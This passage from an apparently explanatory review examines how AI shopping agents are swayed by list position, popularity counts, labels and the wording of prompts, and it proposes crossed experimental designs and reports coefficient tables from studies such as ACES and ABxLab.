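The increase is unlikely to come from extra information, though, because both conditions displayed the counts, and an agent that read the whole list would have had the same information about the songs in either. The increase must come from position on the page, from popular titles being easier to find, or from the sentence about sorting, which may have drawn attention to the counts. Feedback would then enlarge it, because a slight preference for the top title leads to more recommendations for that song, which keep it at the top. The 65% therefore does not measure how strongly any single agent favours the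 top.

### How good the popularity ranking was

Whether popularity was worth following depended on the model. Under strong influence, the correlation between a song's share of recommendations and its share in the independent condition was 0.815 for GPT-5, 0.557 for people and 0.118 for Gemma 3 4B. If the shares followed a bell curve, a correlation of r would mean that the more popular of two songs was also the one with more independent appeal with probability

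1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This gives about 80% for GPT-5, 69% for people and 54% for Gemma 3 4B. These figures are rough because the real shares are quite skewed, but GPT-5's ranking resembles the honestly sorted site in the example, and Gemma's is close to the shuffled one.

In the Gemma groups, each song's share of recommendations among the first 30 agents predicted its share among all later agents, with a correlation of 0.998. The later recommendations mostly repeated the early ones, so they added little evidence about the songs. Even a shop's honestly sorted best-seller list could lose its value in the same way if many of the buyers were agents that followed the list.

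### What a shuffled list can diagnose

To test whether agents favored certain places in the list, Hashemi and colleagues recounted the selections in the independent condition by place instead of by song. If place had no effect, each of the 48 places would get about 2.1% of selections, or about 120 of the 5,760 made by the 1,440 agents. Chance would typically move that count by about 11. For most models, selections were spread roughly evenly. Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini chose early places modestly more often than later ones. People favored early places far more strongly, perhaps because few people can take in 48 titles.

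Because agents were randomly assigned to conditions, Hashemi and colleagues reason that the position habits they measured on random lists may also hold on sorted ones. If so, position accounts for part of the concentration under strong influence, and this part is much larger for people than for models. The comparison would then overstate how susceptible people are to popularity, and the true gap between people and models would be wider than reported. The researchers also note that visible counts might make agents favour early positions more, in which case position could explain part of the models' response to strong influence.

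The study's data partly address that worry. Agents in the weak-influence condition also saw counts, and for most models their selections were again close to even across the list. But no condition tests how position alone affects an agent that knows the list is sorted. Random assignment makes the agents comparable across conditions, but they may still use position differently in each one. An agent that ignores position on a list with no stated order might rely on it heavily after reading that the most popular titles come first. The even distribution is good evidence against a fixed habit of taking early items, but it doesn't show whether agents infer anything from rank.

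### Crossing popularity with position

Hashemi and colleagues propose a test that lists the songs from least to most popular. A habit of picking early items would then lead to more choices of the least popular songs, while a response to popularity would lead to more choices from the bottom of the list.

Testing both the sorted list and its reverse separates the effect of position from the effect of popularity. Suppose an agent chooses between two products, where being listed first multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by s and being more popular multiplies them by c. The popular product's odds are then s × c when it is first and c/s when it is second. If the agent chooses it 80% of the time when it is first (odds of 4) and 50% when it is second (odds of 1), then c = √(4 × 1) = 2 and s = √(4/1) = 2. The sorted list alone gives only s × c = 4, which is equally consistent with an agent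 influenced only by popularity and one influenced only by position.

Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, used a statistical model to separate the effect of displayed vote counts from that of position. Their human participants voted for interesting items in a list of 100 science stories. From randomly ordered lists without vote counts, they estimated each story's appeal and how likely people were to look at each position, and multiplied the two to predict votes. They then compared these predictions with the votes on lists that displayed counts. After this adjustment, the stories with the highest counts got about twice as many votes as those with the lowest. The corresponding ratio was about three for appeal and four for position. This method assumes that position has the same effect with and without counts. Hogg and Lerman suggest displaying false counts,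 which an experimenter could assign independently of position and appeal.

These designs separate popularity from position, but they don't show whether an agent favours the top slot out of habit or because it infers quality from rank. To find out, an experimenter has to control what the agent believes about the order. The prompt can state that the order is random or that the best products come first. The table gives the top product's selection share when the products look alike, for an agent with a position habit of 0.6 and for one that only infers quality from rank.

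| Statement in the prompt | Habit only | Inference only |
|---|---|---|
| The order is random | 80% | 50% |
| The best products come first | 80% | 100% |

The first row measures the habit, and the change between the rows measures the inference, provided that the agent believes the prompt.

The experimenter should also vary whether the statement is true. If the products look alike, this won't change what a trusting agent buys, but it will change how often the agent gets the better product, which shows the value of following rank. If the products differ visibly, it would also test whether the agent stops trusting a ranking that the product details contradict.

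Sales figures then need to vary independently of position. But if the prompt says the list is sorted by sales and the visible figures are out of order, the agent can see that the statement is false. The prompt should therefore say the list is sorted by something the page doesn't display, such as how rarely buyers return each product, while the experimenter assigns the sales figures at random.

### What inference from rank cannot explain

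Some existing results are already hard to explain as inference. In ACES, Allouah and colleagues found that three models favoured different columns of the same grid, and at most one of those preferences could match where a shop puts its best products.

When two products are identical, however, rank can't show which is better. The models tested by Buecheler and colleagues nearly always chose the first one when prices were equal, which is a harmless way to break a tie. GPT-4o mini, Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B also chose it when it cost much more, which is harder to defend, though indifference to price was part of the cause. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet switched to the other product once the first cost about 1% more, so this criticism barely applies to the stronger models.

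Models also favour early items in tasks where the list isn't a ranking. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models' answers moved towards the start of the list as the number of options grew, although the correct answers were spread evenly. Reversing the numbering of the options didn't remove the pattern.

For labels, the equivalent of comparing two identical products is comparing two wordings of the same fact. GPT-4o would pay no more for "Chosen by 25% of shoppers" than for "Chosen by 1 in 4 shoppers". But it accepted a 22.3% premium for "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over another wording of the same fact, so information can't explain that premium.

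The objection is strongest for the top row in ACES, which all three models favoured and where a shop would normally put its most relevant products. Most of the models' position effects remained when they were told to disregard position. This is some evidence against the idea that they were inferring quality from rank, since an agent doing that could have stopped. But the agents weren't told that the order was random, so they could still have believed that the better products were at the top.

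## What changes when the instruction becomes specific

Researchers sometimes study an agent's default by comparing what it buys when told to "buy headphones" with what it buys when asked for cheap headphones. The Notre Dame and IBM study made such comparisons with its value and preference prompts, on pages that never changed.

Comparing a vague request with a specific one shows whether the instruction matters, but not what the agent prefers by default. Suppose the cheaper pair of headphones is listed first and has a discount badge. The agent buys it 82% of the time under the vague request and 94% of the time when the user asks for something cheap. The 82% could come from a preference for low prices, a habit of choosing the first item, or the badge. The 94% doesn't help separate these causes, because the position and the badge were the same in both conditions.

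### Crossing the instruction with the layout

The remedy is to run both the vague and the specific instruction on shuffled pages. In the earlier two-product example, the agent took the first item because of its position 40% of the time and otherwise chose A with a probability of 0.7. Suppose A is the cheaper pair and the specific instruction adds that the user is on a tight budget. An experiment would produce the row for the vague instruction in this table and one of the three rows below it.

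| Instruction | A first | A second | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague: habit 0.4, preference 0.7 | 82% | 42% | 40 | 62% |
| Specific, only the preference rises (to 0.9) | 94% | 54% | 40 | 74% |
| Specific, only the habit falls (to 0.1) | 73% | 63% | 10 | 68% |
| Specific, both change | 91% | 81% | 10 | 86% |

If the instruction changes only the product preference, A's share rises in both positions and the gap between the two shares stays the same. If it changes only the position habit, the two shares move towards each other. If it changes both, A's average share rises a lot and the gap shrinks.

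The agent's preference for A is 0.7 throughout, but a researcher who keeps the page order fixed sees only one column. When A is always first, a weaker habit of picking the first product lowers A's share from 82% to 73%, so asking for cheap headphones appears to make the agent less likely to choose the cheaper pair. When A is always second, the same change raises its share from 42% to 63%, which looks like a strong response to the budget.

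If the first slot works as a bonus, as the conditional logit assumes, a strong enough preference shrinks the gap even when the bonus stays the same. In the vague row, the preference for A has odds of 1.8, which being first multiplies by about 2.5 and being second divides by the same amount. If the instruction raises those odds to 20 and leaves the bonus unchanged, A's share becomes 98% when it is first and 89% when it is second, so the gap falls from 40 points to 9. Researchers should therefore report the estimated position coefficient under each instruction as well as the raw shares.

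The crossed design also needs more data than a simple comparison. With 500 trials split evenly over the four cells, a share near one half has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The change in the gap combines four such shares, so its standard error is about 9 points. 500 trials are therefore enough to detect a fall in the gap from 40 points to 10, but not from 20 to 10.

### Three prompts on the ACES webpage

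In late September 2025, Allouah and colleagues ran a test close to this design, using ACES with three prompts on randomized pages. The default prompt was their usual vague request. The second added "Do not be influenced by the position of the product" and a list of criteria ending in "perhaps tags". The third also added "The user is price sensitive."

The table gives the logit coefficients for the webpage. Their standard errors are 0.04 to 0.08 for the position terms and 0.07 to 0.12 for the two labels.

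| Model and prompt | Top row | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | "Sponsored" | "Overall Pick" | Log price | Rating | Log reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, default | 1.250 | −0.298 | 0.505 | 0.399 | −0.330 | 1.009 | −1.740 | 4.886 | 0.431 |
| Ignore position | 1.039 | −0.254 | 0.527 | 0.441 | −0.156 | 0.686 | −1.762 | 5.788 | 0.583 |
| Ignore position, price sensitive | 0.602 | 0.216 | 0.390 | 0.225 | −0.263 | −0.010 | −5.644 | 2.072 | 0.248 |
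| GPT-4.1, default | 1.076 | 1.167 | 0.113 | 0.051 | −0.348 | 0.786 | −1.586 | 7.862 | 0.756 |
| Ignore position | 0.977 | 1.101 | 0.153 | 0.060 | −0.282 | 0.582 | −1.750 | 9.047 | 0.937 |
| Ignore position, price sensitive | 0.616 | 0.634 | −0.113 | −0.102 | −0.280 | 0.089 | −9.243 | 4.345 | 0.535 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, default | 0.659 | −0.247 | −0.701 | 0.092 | −0.223 | 2.183 | −1.957 | 5.739 | 0.491 |
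| Ignore position | 0.420 | −0.058 | −0.361 | 0.297 | −0.419 | 1.482 | −2.035 | 5.965 | 0.636 |
| Ignore position, price sensitive | −0.206 | −0.248 | −0.212 | −0.138 | −0.260 | 0.285 | −6.612 | 1.453 | 0.179 |

Asking the agents to ignore position had little effect. Among otherwise equal products, the top row's share of selections fell from 78% to 74% for Claude Sonnet 4, from 75% to 73% for GPT-4.1 and from 66% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An agent that ignored rows would choose from the top one 50% of the time.

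Allouah and colleagues call the change statistically significant only for Gemini. Based on the published standard errors, it also seems significant for Claude Sonnet 4, whose drop of 0.21 is small but more than three times its standard error if the runs were independent.

This comparison only works if the default and altered prompts are run at about the same time. Gemini's preference for the top row grew between August and September, so comparing the August default with the September "ignore position" run would have made it look as if the instruction slightly strengthened that preference.

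### One sentence about price

The last two prompts differ only in the sentence about price, so comparing them isolates its effect. The price coefficient became three to five times as large. The top-row coefficient fell by 0.44 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.36 for GPT-4.1 and 0.63 for Gemini, each at least twice the drop that followed the request to ignore position. Gemini ended up slightly favouring the bottom row. A model's position bias under one instruction is therefore a poor guide to its bias under another, even on the same pages.

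The size of the remaining position effect depends on the unit, and in money it is very small. Under the default prompt, a place in the top row offset roughly a doubling of the price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. With the price-sensitive user, it offset price increases of only 11% and 7%, respectively. For Gemini, a product in the top row had to be about 3% cheaper to do as well as one below it.

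Measured in rating stars, the effect of the top row hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. For Claude Sonnet 4, it was equivalent to 0.26 stars under the default prompt and 0.29 with the price-sensitive user. For GPT-4.1, it was 0.14 stars in both cases. The weights on the row and on ratings had both fallen. Price may have reduced the influence of both while leaving their relative weight about the same.

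So if a shopper cares about price and says so, a product's position on the page will seldom make them overpay by much, but it can still decide between products with similar prices. Based on the published coefficients, GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left product among eight equal ones 26% of the time, down from 37% under the default but still about twice an even share.

### The same prompts on a ranked list

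Allouah and colleagues repeated the three prompts in the text-only shop. The position terms here compare each rank with the eighth and last.

| Model and prompt | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | "Sponsored" | "Overall Pick" | Log price | Rating | Log reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, default | 2.010 | 1.370 | 1.357 | −0.673 | 2.538 | −2.575 | 9.701 | 0.800 |
| Ignore position | 1.947 | 1.017 | 0.992 | −0.676 | 1.481 | −2.564 | 10.767 | 0.990 |
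| Ignore position, price sensitive | 1.150 | 0.753 | 0.854 | −0.234 | 0.395 | −6.206 | 3.273 | 0.373 |
| GPT-4.1, default | 1.078 | 0.125 | 0.312 | −1.815 | 2.421 | −2.371 | 11.373 | 0.944 |
| Ignore position | 0.743 | −0.135 | 0.175 | −1.626 | 1.188 | −2.414 | 12.177 | 1.212 |
| Ignore position, price sensitive | 0.044 | −0.204 | −0.142 | −0.556 | 0.117 | −9.287 | 3.114 | 0.278 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, default | 0.394 | 0.256 | 0.677 | −0.124 | 3.175 | −2.517 | 5.673 | 0.814 |
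| Ignore position | 0.487 | 0.140 | 0.514 | −0.125 | 1.773 | −2.555 | 5.429 | 0.944 |
| Ignore position, price sensitive | 0.120 | 0.369 | 0.265 | −0.088 | 0.935 | −7.915 | 4.293 | 0.518 |

Price again outweighed most other considerations. With the price-sensitive user, GPT-4.1 almost completely lost its preference for the first product. That product's share among eight equal products was 27% under the default, 24% when the prompt asked the model to ignore position, and 15% with the price-sensitive user. Claude Sonnet 4 kept more of its preference, with a share of 21% for the price-sensitive user. Gemini's position effects for that user were too small to distinguish from zero, but its estimates are rough.

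When price became important, the "Sponsored" penalty persisted on the webpage but shrank by about two-thirds in the list for both Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. Purchases also seem to have become concentrated on fewer products. The size of the regressions implies that GPT-4.1 chose 52 of the 64 products at least once under the default prompt, and 44 when the user was price-sensitive.

### When the prompt mentions position

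When Claude Sonnet 4 was asked to ignore position in the list, first place's estimated share among equal products rose from 30% to 35%, at the expense of the places just below it. This happened even though all seven position coefficients fell, because the coefficient for first place fell the least. Allouah and colleagues describe the position effects as attenuated.

Naming position may draw the model's attention to it. The new list of criteria may also have changed how the agent compared products, with a side effect on the ranks. The prompt did act partly as a list of criteria, since all three models gave more weight in both shops to the number of reviews, and less weight to the "Overall Pick" badge, which the prompt had demoted to "perhaps".

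Separating these explanations would require prompts that ACES didn't include. A prompt that lists the criteria without mentioning position would isolate the effect of the list. A prompt with only "The user is price sensitive" would test whether stating the user's wishes is enough to reduce position effects. Adding that second prompt would also complete the four combinations of the two sentences, so researchers could check whether their effects are additive.

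Telling an agent to disregard position is a weak remedy, and the evidence for telling it what the user wants is better but indirect. Allouah and colleagues conclude that removing the bias will probably require design changes. For example, an agent's operator could show the model the same products in several random orders and buy the one it picks most often. This requires more model calls, but it doesn't depend on the model correcting a bias it may not be able to detect.

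### User profiles in ABxLab

Cherep and colleagues varied the user instead. In a follow-up with six models, they added a sentence about the user to ABxLab's task of buying the best product from two open tabs. Each profile had an opposite:

- on price, the user is on a tight budget, or will pay more for a better product
- on ratings, the user values highly rated products, or doesn't put much stock in what other customers think
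- on experts, the user highly values their recommendations, or doesn't trust them

A further pair of profiles combined the price and rating sentences.

The agents responded very strongly to specific instructions. When the user distrusted experts, the added endorsement lost nearly all its effect and occasionally made the agent less likely to choose the product, while price and rating still influenced the choice. The agents chose the endorsed product almost every time when the user valued experts, and mostly stopped responding to price and rating. The price and rating profiles followed the same pattern, and playing down ratings made price matter more. Cherep and colleagues report these results in a chart and in words, so the size of each shift is known less precisely than in ACES.

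One study concludes that user profiles act like switches that reorganise the agent's decision rules. ACES suggests a more gradual change, because its agents kept responding to ratings and reviews after they learned that the user was price sensitive. The two findings may be compatible, because a bigger weight on price can look like a switch when there are only two products and a large price gap. Based on the webpage coefficients, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product that costs a third less than an otherwise equal rival about 67% of the time under the default prompt, and 91% of the time for the price-sensitive user. For GPT-4.1, the figures are 66% and 98%.

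Cherep and colleagues report only the responses to price, rating and endorsement, so it is unknown whether the profiles reduced order effects. Those effects may have been small already. The products in a pair must have differed in rating, since the study measured a rating effect, and order affected few models' choices between such products.

The pairs with equal ratings and prices, where order affected most models, would make a harder test. An instruction can only settle a choice between products that differ in something it mentions, so a tight budget might not reduce the order effect when both products have the same price.

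### Requests that leave less to the agent

At the other extreme, a request can be so specific that only one product fits. Allouah and colleagues also asked agents for a product within a budget, of a given colour or from a given brand, on shuffled pages where exactly one listing qualified. Over 50 trials for each task and category, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and the two Gemini Flash models made almost no errors. Position evidently doesn't stop these models from following a clear instruction. But a request for headphones under $100 usually leaves dozens of candidates, and the agent's choice among them still depends on its defaults.

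*AgenticShop* (2026), a benchmark for product search, distinguishes several levels of specificity in user requests. A user may give an exact product title, describe key features, combine a brand with a type of product, or express only a vague interest in a category. Testing each level on shuffled pages would show how quickly position effects fade as requests become more specific.

Other experiments measure how well agents serve the user rather than how position affects them. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) had a model choose among Amazon sellers of the same product who differed in price, delivery time and ratings. Targeted instructions moved its choices towards what the user needed. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), the average accuracy of seven models was 51.8% on tasks with at most one implicit requirement, 36.1% with two and 27.2% with three or more. Tasks with more implicit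 requirements may be harder in other ways, but the drop fits the idea that agents fill gaps in a request with choices the user didn't want.

### Several wordings of the same vague request

Comparing one vague prompt with one specific prompt is also weak evidence because another vague prompt might have given a different default. Buecheler and colleagues asked GPT-4o the same question in four wordings. The best-seller claim that mentions 10,000 customers was worth a premium of 12.0%, 17.7%, 10.2% or 16.7%, depending on the wording. The claim that 9 out of 10 buyers keep the product was worth more than the best-seller claim under three of the wordings and less under the other.

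The standard deviation of those four values is 3.6 percentage points. Some of that is sampling noise, because each wording had only 12 trials per product pair and price. But a researcher who used a single wording could easily be several points off the average over wordings, and running more trials with the same wording wouldn't correct for the choice of wording. If the four wordings are a fair sample of how people ask, the average of the four values has a standard error of about 1.8 points.

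Rewording the question can also change how position affects the choice. When one of two equally priced headphones had the sentence "Chosen by over 1,000 customers," Jev, the model that returns probabilities, always picked the first with the original question but sometimes picked the second with each of the three paraphrases.

Suppose an agent shopping on shuffled pages buys headphones A 55%, 60%, 64% and 69% of the time under four wordings of a vague request, and 70% of the time when the user mentions a budget. A researcher who had tested only the first vague wording would report that mentioning a budget had a 15-point effect, while one who had tested only the fourth would report a 1-point effect. Testing several wordings of the budget request as well would show whether the vague and specific requests differ as groups.

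The wordings should also resemble what shoppers type. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations by AI systems, notes that most earlier work sends researcher-designed queries through programming interfaces instead of the products consumers use. ABxLab's request for the best product from the open tabs is a clear instruction for an experiment, but few people shop that way, so the default it produces may differ from the one shoppers would get.
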